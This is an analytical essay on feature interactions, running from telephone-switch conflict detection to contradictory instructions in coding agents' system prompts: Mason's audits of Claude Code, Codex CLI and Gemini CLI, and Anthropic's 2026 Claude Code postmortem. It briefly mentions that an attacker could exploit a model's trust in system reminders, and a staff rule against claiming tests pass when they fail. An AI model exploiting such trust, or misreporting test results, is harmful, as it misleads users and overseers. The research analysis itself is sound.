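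Au and Atlee tested their software against the Bellcore benchmark, which has 23 conflicts if both parts of one example count separately. They could describe 15 of the benchmark's 19 features and detected 11 of the conflicts. They expected to detect four more, including the cases in which forwarding defeats originating call screening, once they had finished the part of the program that checked properties. Seven of the remaining eight involved features or services that their notation could not describe, such as hotel billing, and the last depended on exact timing.

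The result pleasantly surprised Au and Atlee, but it measures how well the software found conflicts researchers already knew about. It is weaker evidence of how well the software would find conflicts involving a new feature.

A 1998 contest allowed a fairer comparison. According to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000), participants had to use automated tools to find conflicts between pairs of features, working only from the features' requirements. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) reports that six contestants entered. They had five months to analyse ten features and then just over two weeks to add two more.

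Du Bousquet and her colleagues in Grenoble won the prize for the best tool. Their program, Lutess, simulated four telephone users who acted at random but did only what was physically possible. For example, no user could hang up twice without lifting the receiver in between. Another program checked for violations of the features' properties. The team tested 78 configurations of one or two features, each with about a million test cases.

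Lutess reported 83 interactions. The organisers' list did not include 14 of these, and Lutess missed 19 that were on it. The list contained the interactions the organisers believed existed, so the score partly measures agreement with their judgement.

Most of the errors came from the properties the team had written. One feature, Teen Line, blocked outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller entered a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not have to pay for any calls during those hours, a requirement the organisers had not intended. If an incoming call was forwarded, the subscriber did have to pay, so Lutess reported a conflict.

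The missed conflicts had a similar cause. Hanging up usually ends a call, but with call waiting it can be a step within a call. The feature descriptions did not define "ending a call", so the team never wrote a property about it, and even a million tests could not reveal a violation. Anyone who tried to turn a prompt's English instructions into properties would face the same problem with unwritten assumptions.

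Du Bousquet also tried a model checker on 12 pairs of features. It completed its model for eight pairs and ran out of time or memory on the other four. Even the simplest pairs required more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions. Lutess had found 12 conflicts among the 12 pairs. The model checker found six of them, and the other six were all in the four pairs whose models it could not complete.

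When the model checker finished, it could prove that a property held, which testing could not do even when it found no violations. The experiment ran on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory, so a modern computer might handle the same pairs easily, but each additional feature or user would still multiply the number of states.

### Thin evidence from industry

In 2003, Calder and colleagues reviewed more than a decade of research on feature conflicts. For every publication on on-line techniques, they found roughly two on software engineering and four on formal methods. Few publications reported industrial-scale trials, and most case studies covered a small number of features whose conflicts the researchers already knew about. One exception was the use of a model checker to verify parts of Lucent's PathStar access server.

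They found no conclusive study of on-line methods in industrial use. Only two products appeared to have implemented such a method: Mitel's MediaPath, in which features exchanged information through a shared data space, and an experimental platform called Touring Machine. They write that a pessimist would conclude that the problem remained unsolved and the field had failed.

Calder and colleagues considered that verdict too simple. Formal methods had greatly improved researchers' understanding of the problem, and companies might have been using parts of the research without publishing anything, since competition made them reluctant to discuss their methods. Calder and colleagues also suggested that designers may have managed well enough by handling conflicts pragmatically before release, and that on-line methods required network changes that were too expensive.

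Two commercial manuals fit that explanation. Cisco's *Network and Subscriber Feature Descriptions* (2011) has a chapter on feature interactions that covers precedence, features that inhibit others, and special cases such as Do Not Disturb combined with forwarding on busy. Avaya's *Interactions for Do Not Disturb* lists how Do Not Disturb interacts with other features. For example, an automatic callback still rings the telephone even when Do Not Disturb is on, and a wake-up call turns Do Not Disturb off and alerts the guest.

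The wake-up rule makes sense because a hotel guest who has asked for a call at seven presumably wants it to get through. A general rule that Do Not Disturb blocks every call would stop it. The manuals don't describe how the companies found these cases, but they show that customers still needed feature-by-feature explanations long after researchers had begun to automate the detection of conflicts.

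### Interactions in other software

Later researchers looked for feature interactions in ordinary software. For *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues examined four widely used programs and measured a different kind of interaction in each:

| Program | Optional features | What counted as an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, an operating-system kernel | 9,102 | Code included only under a particular combination of settings |
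| BusyBox, a set of system utilities | 792 | A path between parts of the program that exists only with certain features |
| GCC, a compiler collection | 171 | A reported fault that appears only with certain options together |
| Apache, a web server | 9 | Performance that differs from the sum of the features' separate effects |

They found that all four programs had interactions among three or more features, which a check of every pair could miss. Most interactions involved ten features or fewer, though one in Linux involved 34. Interactions that users could observe, such as faults and changes in speed, rarely involved many features.

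These counts don't measure conflicts. The Linux code that depends on several settings may exist to make those settings work together. The GCC figures come closest to what a user would recognise as a conflict, since they are based on reported faults.

There are still far too many possible combinations to examine. If the twenty optional pieces of Claude Code's leaked prompt could all be switched independently, they would make 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. Apel and colleagues expect actual interactions to be much rarer than possible ones, because systems built from optional features would otherwise be impractical. They call their results preliminary and warn against generalising from them. All four programs were mature, so their developers may have fixed many harmful interactions before the study.

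## An audit of three coding agents' prompts

In *Arbiter*, Tony Mason (2026), of the University of British Columbia and the Georgia Institute of Technology, looked for interactions among the instructions in three coding agents' system prompts. The audit covered Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI as they stood in February 2026. Their instructions are mostly English, whereas model checkers work on formal descriptions. Mason used two methods. One compares labelled passages in pairs under fixed rules. In the other, a series of language models read the prompt and note anything interesting.

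The paper appeared in March 2026. Mason issued a corrected version in October, after an outside review and a check of the stored data. The corrected version withdraws several claims about the second method but leaves the counts unchanged.

### How Mason obtained the prompts

Claude Code's prompt, version 2.1.50, was the longest at 1,490 lines, including instructions for more than 15 tools. Mason extracted it from the package Anthropic publishes for installation. Anthropic has since cut most of the text for its newer models. Codex CLI keeps its prompt in a public file of 298 lines. Gemini CLI builds its prompt at run time from separate functions, and switches determine which sections it includes. Mason wrote a program that ran these functions with as many switches on as possible, which produced a prompt of 245 lines.

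Perhaps few users receive that combination. *Gemini CLI Context Management Research* (lin-guanguo, 2026) lists sections that the program includes only in planning mode, only inside a code repository, or only when the agent acts without asking for approval. An audit with every switch on may report clashes between sections that no user receives together, and it can't reveal a problem that arises only when a section is missing.

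Mason later examined 49 Claude Code sessions captured in early March 2026. Only the description of the environment, such as the working folder and the date, varied among sessions on the same version. The leaked source contained twenty optional pieces, so these sessions probably had similar settings.

### Comparing blocks in pairs

Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks, each a continuous passage, and labelled them by hand. The labels record each block's modality (whether it requires, forbids, advises or informs), its scope (the topics or tools it governs), its layer in the system, and its category, such as security or workflow.

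Five rules then define what to look for:

| Rule | What it looks for | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate-prohibition conflict | One block requires what another forbids | A program and a language model |
| Scope overlap | Two blocks govern the same behaviour | A language model |
| Priority ambiguity | Two blocks with no clear order of importance | A program |
| Implicit dependency | One block affects another without mentioning it | A language model |
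| Verbatim duplication | The same text in two places | A program |

Applying all five rules to every pairing of the 56 blocks would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks, including each pair in both orders and each block paired with itself. Checking each pair of different blocks only once would take 7,700 checks, which is still a large number if many of them need a language model.

Mason therefore filters the pairs first, as telephone engineers did with pairs of features. A filtering rule may require that two blocks share a scope, or that one is a mandate and the other a prohibition. This leaves 100 to 200 relevant pairs.

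Mason calls the method exhaustive within its frame because it checks every pair that a rule covers, but the labels determine which pairs those are. If the labeller overlooks that a block about web searches also affects the length of answers, the filter may discard its pairing with the advice to be concise. Like the filter for Mitel's features, the method also considers only two blocks at a time.

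### The to-do tool

Claude Code had a tool called TodoWrite, which the model used to keep a list of its tasks. The general instructions required the model to use it "VERY frequently", and a second passage reinforced this with "ALWAYS". But the instructions for making a commit and those for opening a pull request both contained "NEVER use TodoWrite".

The first rule applies to the general instructions and the commit instructions as follows:

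| | General instructions | Commit instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The to-do tool, in all work | The to-do tool, during a commit |
| Modality | Mandate | Prohibition |
| Content | Use it very frequently | Never use it |

The two instructions overlap in scope and have opposed modalities, so the pair passes the filter. A model could not follow both during a commit, and Mason rates the contradiction as critical.

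The audit reports four critical contradictions because two passages require the tool, two workflows forbid it, and each pair counts separately. One edit would remove all four. Mason suggests exempting those workflows from the general instruction.

It is less obvious whether the contradiction does any harm. People usually read a specific rule as an exception to a general one, and a model that did the same would not use the tool during commits. But suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix the login bug and commit the change, and the model puts both steps on its list. After the commit, it has to either use the forbidden tool to tick off the second step or leave the list showing unfinished work. Treating the specific rule as an exception doesn't settle which it should do, so somebody at Anthropic would have to decide.

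### The 21 patterns

The pairwise method yielded 21 patterns in Claude Code's prompt. Mason did not apply it to the other two.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do tool; never use it in commits |
| Scope overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places |
| Priority ambiguity | 2 | Run tool calls in parallel; carry out the commit steps in order |
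| Implicit dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools; general policy forbids changing files through the command line |

Apart from the contradictions, Mason rates three scope overlaps as major and every other pattern as minor. Most of the overlaps are not conflicts. For instance, the rule about reading a file before changing it appears in a general section and in the descriptions of the two tools that change files. The three versions differ in wording but agree, so a model can follow them all, though a programmer could later change one and forget the others. A few overlaps do involve tension, such as the one between advice to be concise and a requirement to give sources after a web search.

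The planning-mode example may even be intentional. One rule restricts the editing tools and another rules out the command line, so the model has no permitted way to change a file, which is arguably the purpose of a planning mode. Mason calls this an undeclared "dead zone" because no passage states the rules' combined effect.

According to Mason, 20 of the 21 patterns were "statically detectable", meaning that a program could find them from scopes and modalities without a language model. The paper's text gives the planning-mode pattern as the exception, but its list of patterns marks a different one, the tension between being concise and using the to-do tool often.

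The claim also assumes that the blocks are already labelled. A program can easily compare "mandate" with "prohibition" once somebody has read both passages and labelled them that way. Three of Mason's five rules use a language model for at least part of the check. Mason did not run a purely static checker and count what it found, so the 95% figure is an opinion about what such a checker could do with well-labelled blocks.

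### Ten models reading in turn

Fixed rules can find only the kinds of problems that someone has written a rule for. For the second method, Mason gave a model the whole prompt and asked it to explore whatever it judged interesting. The request included some hints, the first of which was to look for instructions that seem to contradict each other. The model also recorded what it had not explored and voted on whether another reader would be worthwhile.

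The next reader was a different model, which received all the earlier findings and an instruction not to repeat them. Each model chose its own categories and rated its findings on a four-step scale from "curious" to "alarming", where "alarming" meant a problem that the prompt's structure was certain to cause.

| Agent | Readings | Findings | Rated "alarming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 | 116 | 12 |
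| Codex CLI | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 21 | 2 |

Mason puts the cost of the 152 findings at $0.27, excluding one reading by Claude Opus 4.6 that a subscription covered. The models found problems that none of the five rules covered. In Codex CLI's prompt, these were an empty section under a heading and confusion over whether the agent's name referred to the model or the program. In Claude Code's prompt, the problem was that an attacker could exploit the model's trust in system reminders.

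The counts for the three products aren't comparable, because the readings stopped at different points. Mason's rule was to stop after three successive models voted against another reading, but only the Claude Code run followed it. The first "no" in that run came from the eighth model, when the total was 94 findings. The ninth and tenth models also voted "no" but added 22 findings between them. The Codex and Gemini runs ended at the first "no", so they may have missed many findings.

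Mason also argues that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot be the one that detects it, because the judgement that lets a model work around a contradiction also hides the contradiction from it. This claim seems too strong. The first reader of Claude Code's prompt was Claude Opus 4.6, which belongs to the same model family that runs Claude Code, and Mason lists structural contradictions among the main subjects of that model's review. A model may well overlook a contradiction while making a commit and still notice it when asked to review the prompt.

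### What the October version corrects

The first version of the paper stated that the stopping rule had worked for all three prompts. The October version reports that only the Claude Code run applied it in full.

The second correction matters more. Language models can invent problems, and the first version described two safeguards against this, human review of every finding and confirmation by other models. Mason read the findings while sorting them into themes but did not record whether any were correct. Other models could not have confirmed a finding because each was instructed not to repeat earlier ones. The share of the 152 findings that are correct is therefore unknown, and the low price covers only the search, not checking the results.

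The third correction concerns the claim that different models find different kinds of problem. Kimi K2.5, for example, concentrated on wasted resources, and GLM 4.7 on data integrity. But the models were told to avoid what earlier readers had found, and that instruction would lead any model to look for something new. To separate the two explanations, Mason would have to run one model repeatedly under the same instruction and also vary the order of the models. Mason now presents the claim as a hypothesis and estimates that the repeated run would cost less than a dollar.

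Mason alone labelled the blocks behind the 21 patterns, and a second labeller might have divided the text differently or treated the to-do rules as a general rule with exceptions. The patterns are also both the result of the pairwise method and the standard for judging it.

Mason's broadest claim is that a prompt's design is linked to the kinds of fault it has. Mason argues that Claude Code's single long prompt gathers contradictions as it grows, Codex CLI's short prompt gains consistency but loses capability, and Gemini CLI's modular prompt has faults where its modules meet. But the audit covers only one prompt of each design, and the prompts also differ in length and in how much scrutiny they received. The label "monolithic" is also doubtful for Claude Code, because the leaked source code assembled the prompt from many pieces, so by then the label described only how the finished text looked.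 Mason acknowledges that the link is a hypothesis and that testing it would take more prompts of each kind.

### Saved preferences in Gemini CLI

One of the two "alarming" findings about Gemini CLI concerns memory. Users could ask the agent to remember a preference, which the model would store with the save_memory tool. During compaction, a model summarised the conversation under fixed headings, following instructions that described the summary as the agent's "only" memory of the past. Mason reports that none of the headings was for saved memories and concludes that compaction was "structurally guaranteed" to delete every saved preference.

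Google's documentation describes a different route for saved memories. *Memory Tool (`save_memory`)* says that the tool adds the fact to a file named GEMINI.md in the user's home directory, and that the program loads this file in later sessions. An October 2025 version of *Provide Context with GEMINI.md Files*, which predates the audit, says that the program sends the contents of such files to the model "with every prompt".

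Two accounts of the source code explain why compaction leaves this text intact. leslieo2, in *Dive into Context Engineering*, traces the contents of GEMINI.md into the system prompt, which the program rebuilds whenever it starts a chat, as it does during compaction. sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), in *Gemini CLI context compression*, shows that the summary replaces only part of the conversation history, and that the system instruction is a separate field.

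Suppose a user asked the agent last week to prefer one testing library, and today's session becomes long enough for compaction:

1. At the start of the session, the program reads the preference from GEMINI.md and puts it in the system prompt.
2. When the conversation reaches half of the model's input limit, the program has a model summarise roughly the oldest 70% of the history.
3. The program builds a new history from a description of the environment, the summary and the most recent messages.
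4. The next request contains this new history and the system prompt, which still includes the preference.

The preference survives even if the summary leaves it out. So the finding, as Mason states it, is wrong.

A narrower failure may be possible, in which the agent loses a saved fact during a session. Google's *Manage context and memory* says that if users edit a GEMINI.md file by hand during a session, the agent won't know about the change until they reload the file. It is unclear whether the program also fails to refresh its copy after the model saves a fact. If it does, the fact would be missing from the system prompt for the rest of the session, and a compaction could remove the only mention of it from the history. The file would still contain the fact for the next session.

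The summary's headings have also changed. The version that leslieo2 describes had five, for the goal, key knowledge, the state of the files, recent actions and the current plan. By early March 2026, according to sam-saffron-jarvis, there was also a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. After the first draft, the program asks the model whether it has left out any user constraints. The summary therefore also has a place for preferences that the user mentioned in conversation but never saved, although a model might still omit them.

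Mason cites an urgent bug that Google had filed about compaction as independent confirmation of the finding. But that bug was an endless loop, and Google fixed it by reordering the steps and shortening long inputs. The fix added no field for saved memories, which Mason takes as a sign that Google had missed the deeper problem. A simpler explanation is that saved memories didn't need a field because they were already in the system prompt. The October corrections did not change this finding.

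The mistake was easy to make from the prompt alone. The prompt mentioned a tool for saving facts and gave a summary format that had no place for them. The harness connected the two through a file on disk that the program loads again. The phrase about the agent's only memory was meant to make the summarising model thorough, but an auditor could easily read it as describing the whole system.

A finding about Claude Code has the same weakness. The prompt allowed helper agents to use every tool, including the one that starts helper agents, so it seemed to permit an endless chain of them. Mason notes that other mechanisms, which the prompt doesn't mention, limit the chain's depth.

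The design may already be out of date. In May 2026, project contributor SandyTao520 (2026) proposed removing save_memory and having the model edit the memory files directly. The proposal kept a line in the prompt to tell the model that there is no save_memory tool.

### One sentence per tool call, three lines in all

The other "alarming" finding involves two instructions about what the model writes. "Explain Before Acting" requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, while "Minimal Output" requires fewer than three lines and forbids "mechanical tool-use narration".

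Suppose the agent has to read the login code, search for other uses of a function, edit two files and run the tests. That takes five tool calls and therefore five sentences of explanation. If the limit applies to everything the model writes during the task, five sentences will hardly fit in two lines.

Mason thinks it is impossible to follow both instructions in any task with several tool calls. Reading the prompt is a much better way to detect a conflict here than it was for saved preferences, because both instructions concern the model's own words and no file or later step supplies the missing sentences. A programmer could add code to shorten the output, but that would remove the explanations.

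Whether it is "impossible" to follow both rules depends on their exact wording. In a summary on Mintlify, a documentation site, a Gemini CLI prompt applies the limit to each response, and only "when practical". If each tool call comes in a separate response, one sentence per response satisfies both rules. "When practical" would also allow a longer answer. On narration, a model could explain why it needs a file without mechanically announcing that it is about to open one.

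The instructions therefore conflict if read strictly, though the conflict is manageable on a looser reading. Two models, or one model on two occasions, could resolve it differently, and a user who saw little explanation would not know that the prompt had also required more. Finding out how often this happens requires running the agent.

### Removing blocks and measuring behaviour

*Arbiter* included no tests of behaviour. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) added some, using the same version of Claude Code's prompt. Mason used ablation, which means removing one piece of a prompt and measuring what changes. Of the 56 blocks, 22 could be removed without breaking the tools or the security rules. For each of these, Mason wrote a probe, a user message designed to show whether the model follows that block. Each probe was scored from 0 to 1.

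The main results come from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. With all blocks present and the prompt in English, it averaged 0.853 over the 22 probes. Mason also had a model translate the prompt into Spanish, Mandarin and French, while the user's messages stayed in English. The average with the Spanish prompt was 0.736. The table gives the change in the average when Mason removed one block:

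| Block removed | English prompt | Spanish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Give no time estimates | −0.140 | +0.078 |
| Create no unnecessary files | −0.099 | +0.066 |
| Avoid over-engineering | −0.098 | +0.033 |
| Repeated instruction to use the to-do tool | −0.090 | +0.057 |
| Be objective | −0.054 | +0.102 |

In English, removing any of the blocks made the model follow the instructions less well overall. Some of this is expected, because the model no longer sees the instruction that the removed block's probe tests. But one probe falling from 1 to 0 would lower an average of 22 by only about 0.045. All five losses are larger than that, so the model must also have become worse at following other blocks. For example, the rule against time estimates apparently helped the model follow rules about quite different matters.

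The fourth row is directly relevant to the audit because *Arbiter* had counted the reinforcing passage about the to-do tool in two of its four critical contradictions. An editor who relied on the audit might have deleted the passage as redundant and contradictory. In English, deleting what appears to be the same passage made Haiku's overall score worse.

Mason also tested the ban on using the to-do tool in commits, which contradicts the general instruction to use the tool. This contradiction had looked critical from the text alone. With the same English prompt, Haiku obeyed the ban in every trial (a score of 1.00), while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 failed every time (0.00).

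Neutral text could change behaviour as well. The Mandarin prompt was much shorter than the English one, and Mason suspected that this explained some of the differences between languages. To test this, Mason padded the Mandarin version with neutral filler to match the English length. Overall, the models disagreed slightly less, the opposite of what Mason had predicted. But on a probe about handing complex questions to a helper agent, Haiku's score fell from 1.00 to 0.28. A check for opposed instructions would not have flagged the filler, because it contradicted nothing.

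In Spanish, removing most blocks improved the average, and Mason concludes that the translated instructions compete with one another. The evidence for this is weak. When Mason removed blocks in pairs, the average change was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish, which is close to no effect, and the paper does not test the difference statistically. No native speaker checked the translations. One drop in Spanish can be explained by the translation, which turned "Explore", the name of a helper agent, into the verb *explorar*, so the model no longer recognised it as a name.

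Mason attributes the pattern to grammar, theorizing that a series of commands carries a different social weight in Spanish than in English. To test this, Mason rewrote the commit rule as a list of facts, with the to-do tool marked "disabled". The rule's scores then varied 81% less between languages, averaged over four models. None of the 21 unchanged rules showed as large a drop in variation, which gives a p-value of 1/22 (0.045), the lowest possible with 21 comparisons. Most of the reduction came from Haiku, whose score with the Mandarin prompt rose from 0.00 to 1.00.

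Rewriting three Spanish blocks in the same way moved the average effect of removing pairs from +0.010 to −0.055. Some blocks Mason had not rewritten also began to help the model follow other instructions. This fits the theory, but the rewriting changed the layout and sentence structure along with the grammar. In a related comparison, Mason found that "procedural" rules varied 2.9 times as much between languages as "declarative" ones. But the examples of declarative rules include the commands "Do X" and "Don't do X", so this comparison doesn't separate commands from statements of fact.

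The measurements are rough. Mason ran each probe three times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the repetitions add little information. The removal tests used only Haiku, which also graded some of its own answers. The paper gives the number of self-graded probes as 7 in one place and 18 in another. It also reports two scores, 1.00 and 0.00, for Gemini on the commit probe with the Mandarin prompt.

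## Claude Code in 2026: a word limit that passed testing and a prompt cut by 80%

Anthropic also runs ablations on Claude Code's prompt. In April 2026, one led Anthropic to withdraw an instruction released four days earlier. Its 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes weeks of complaints about the agent to this instruction and two other changes.

### Limits of 25 and 100 words

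Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. The company thought this helped on hard problems, but it also meant more output tokens. Its remedies included training, changes to how Claude Code displays the model's thinking, and two new sentences in the system prompt. One was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". The other limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

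In several weeks of internal testing, the team saw no decline in scores on its evaluation tasks. It released the limits with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The limits also applied to two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although the team had added them because of the new model's long answers.

While investigating complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the word limits in its 20 April release.

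Anthropic doesn't explain how a limit on text made the code worse. The 25-word limit had no exception, and it covered the text where the model can record what it has found and what it will do next. Suppose the agent working on the login bug runs the tests and sees three failures, two of them from an older fault. Twenty-five words are hardly enough to explain that, and a fuller note would have stayed in the conversation for later steps. But the model also reasons separately from this text, so a shorter note doesn't necessarily mean it thought less.

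### Two explanations for the drop

In its summary, Anthropic blames the limits "in combination with other prompt changes". The detailed account further down blames one addition to the prompt and mentions no others. These invented scores illustrate the difference:

| Prompt | Limits harmful by themselves | Limits harmful only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the limits nor the other changes | 60 | 60 |
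| Other changes only | 60 | 60 |
| Limits only | 57 | 60 |
| Both | 57 | 57 |

In an ablation, engineers compare the complete prompt (the bottom row) with a version that lacks only the limits ("other changes only"). In both columns, the scores are 57 and 60. To tell whether the limits were simply a bad instruction (the left-hand column) or part of a feature interaction in the telephone engineers' sense (the right-hand column), engineers would need the "limits only" score, which Anthropic has not published.

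Removing the limits fixes the prompt in either case, but testing would have failed for a different reason in each. If the limits were harmful only in combination with the other changes, the early tests may have missed the drop because those changes weren't in the prompt yet. If the limits were harmful by themselves, the early evaluations were too narrow to detect it. The wider set did detect the drop, so narrow evaluations were probably at least part of the problem.

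Anthropic has not identified the other changes or the evaluation. Its "3%" could mean three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. A difference this small takes many tasks to measure reliably. One poor result among many evaluations can occur by chance, though a drop in two models makes that less likely.

### The same limits in the staff version

Anthropic's staff had the limits at least two weeks before the public did. Claude Code's source code leaked on 31 March through an internal debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), an independent reading published the next day, lists the 25- and 100-word limits among the instructions that only Anthropic's staff received. The limits apparently reduced output tokens only slightly, by about 1.2% according to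 *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*.

Anthropic compiled separate builds, or versions of the program, for its staff and for the public. The build process deleted the staff-only text from the public version, so no setting could restore it. The limits were only one of several differences:

| | Staff build | Public build |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Limits of 25 and 100 words | Advice to be "extra concise" |
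| Checking | Run the tests before reporting completion; a second agent tries to break larger changes | Neither requirement |
| Reporting | Never claim that all tests pass when some fail | No such rule |
| Initiative | Mention nearby bugs and mistaken assumptions in the request | No such instruction |

If the limits made the model slightly more likely to skip a check, other instructions in the staff build would still have told it to run the tests and send larger changes to a second agent. The public build had no comparable instructions and already told the model to be brief. The two sentences setting the limits could therefore have been harmful only for customers. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation, and either prompt may have changed between the leak and 16 April.

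The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its employees first and releases only those that they keep using. This is a good way to learn whether people like a feature, but employees test it with a different prompt from the one customers have. In Zave's notation, staff tried B + F1 + F2 and customers received B + F2 + F3, where F1 is the required checking, F2 is the word limits, and F3 is the advice to be extra concise.

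### A lower default and a bug that erased reasoning

Users had been complaining about Claude Code for over a month before the word limits were released. Anthropic attributes the earlier complaints to two changes unrelated to the prompt's wording.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
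| 16 to 20 April | Word limits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The reasoning effort setting affects how long the model thinks. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. In its tests, this made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the program, and users could reverse it with one command. Many users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed at medium. In April, the company restored the higher default.

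The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, which gives the model access to its reasons for earlier edits. If a user came back after more than an hour, Anthropic's service had already discarded its stored processing and had to process the whole history again. Anthropic decided to shorten the history at that point by clearing old reasoning once.

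Instead, the program cleared the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer resumes a session after a long lunch, and the agent works out that a longer login timeout would break the mobile app. That reasoning should have stayed in the history, but the bug discarded it within a turn or two, so the agent might then suggest the longer timeout. Clearing the reasoning also kept the service from reusing its earlier processing, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly early.

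Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and concerned how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed the bug even when they tested public builds. Du Bousquet had seen something similar in telephone features, where a feature with priority could hide the effects of another. The bug also got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

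The lower default and the bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, so a user could have had a model that reasoned less and then lost much of that reasoning. Anthropic hasn't reported whether the two made each other worse. The three changes reached different users on different schedules, so the complaints looked like a general and inconsistent decline.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to edit code before studying it. InfoQ considers her findings a close match for the three causes Anthropic identified, but a general decline in the logs can't show how much each cause contributed.

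InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after 20 April. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, which had promised to remove the numerical limits. The user complained about the phrase "short and concise", which resembles the older advice in the public prompt. The user also wrote a program that countered five suspected problems before each edit, and InfoQ takes the reported improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. That support is weak, because the program addressed several instructions at once and none of them was the word limit.

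### The promised remedies

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to keep removing lines to measure their effects. Any change that might make the agent less capable would get a trial period and a gradual release. The company had also built tools for reviewing prompt changes and added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md that an instruction meant for one model should reach only that model.

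As another remedy, Anthropic is giving its automated code reviewer access to more repositories. It chose this because, in a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

These measures fit the failures fairly well. Sending the limits only to Opus 4.7 would have spared users of the two older models. If more staff used the public build, they would get the same combination of instructions as customers, but this might not have exposed the erased reasoning, because the display change suppressed that bug in public builds too. Removing one line at a time can also miss a problem. If two instructions each make answers too short, removing one leaves the other in force, and the score may not change.

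One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked Anthropic to at least tell users when the system prompt had changed. The company promised to explain its product decisions in more depth on X and GitHub, but did not promise to announce every change.

### Conflicting instructions in staff transcripts

Three months after the postmortem, Anthropic explained why it had cut the system prompt by over 80% for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason was conflicting instructions. Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who wrote the account, describes transcripts of staff sessions in which a single request contained messages such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The system prompt, skills and users' own requests conflicted with one another.

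According to Shihipar, the model can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think more carefully before deciding. A conflict can therefore add time and tokens even when the result is right, and a user who looks only at the result won't notice. Shihipar doesn't report how often this happened or how much extra reasoning it took.

The old system prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Shihipar concedes that this was wrong for some requests, but older models wrote so many incorrect comments that Anthropic accepted the trade-off. The replacement tells the model to write code like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

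Suppose a repository has a ten-line explanation above every function, and a user asks for a new function with suitable documentation. The old rule would conflict with both the request and the team's practice. The new rule would fit both, because it requires matching the surrounding code. It is less helpful in an empty repository, where there is no code to match.

In the version that leaked in March, the rule against comments applied only to staff. Shihipar doesn't distinguish between builds, so it is unclear whether outside users ever had the rule. His transcripts also came from staff, whose prompts contained more instructions about comments than outside users' prompts.

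Anthropic moved some of the missing text elsewhere, so the total amount of instruction that the model can receive has fallen by less than 80%. It turned the instructions on code review and verification into skills and moved advice on using tools into the tool descriptions, some of which the model now looks up only on demand. The old prompt had repeated parts of the tool descriptions because earlier models sometimes needed to see an instruction twice. That fits Mason's finding that Haiku followed the English prompt less well without the repeated passage about the to-do tool.

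Anthropic found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations after the cut. In April, it had also seen no decline from the word limits until it ran more evaluations. The July account doesn't identify the evaluations or the smallest loss they could detect. Shihipar explains that some of the old rules were there to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. Average coding scores are a poor measure of those rules, because the average would hardly change if a model deleted the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks.

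### The case for fewer rules

Prompts tend to grow because people add a rule after each mistake. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) describes a survey of 99 practitioners, who changed their rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Such a rule may stay in the prompt after the model that made the mistake has been replaced. Willison reports the view that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work. Examples may have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Shihipar as saying that they constrain a model that is "more imaginative than the examples we give it".

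OpenAI gives similar advice in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for a model it has since replaced. The company tells developers not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt. Earlier models needed detailed procedures, but with GPT-5.5 these could add noise, limit the solutions the model considers or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and letting the model choose the steps.

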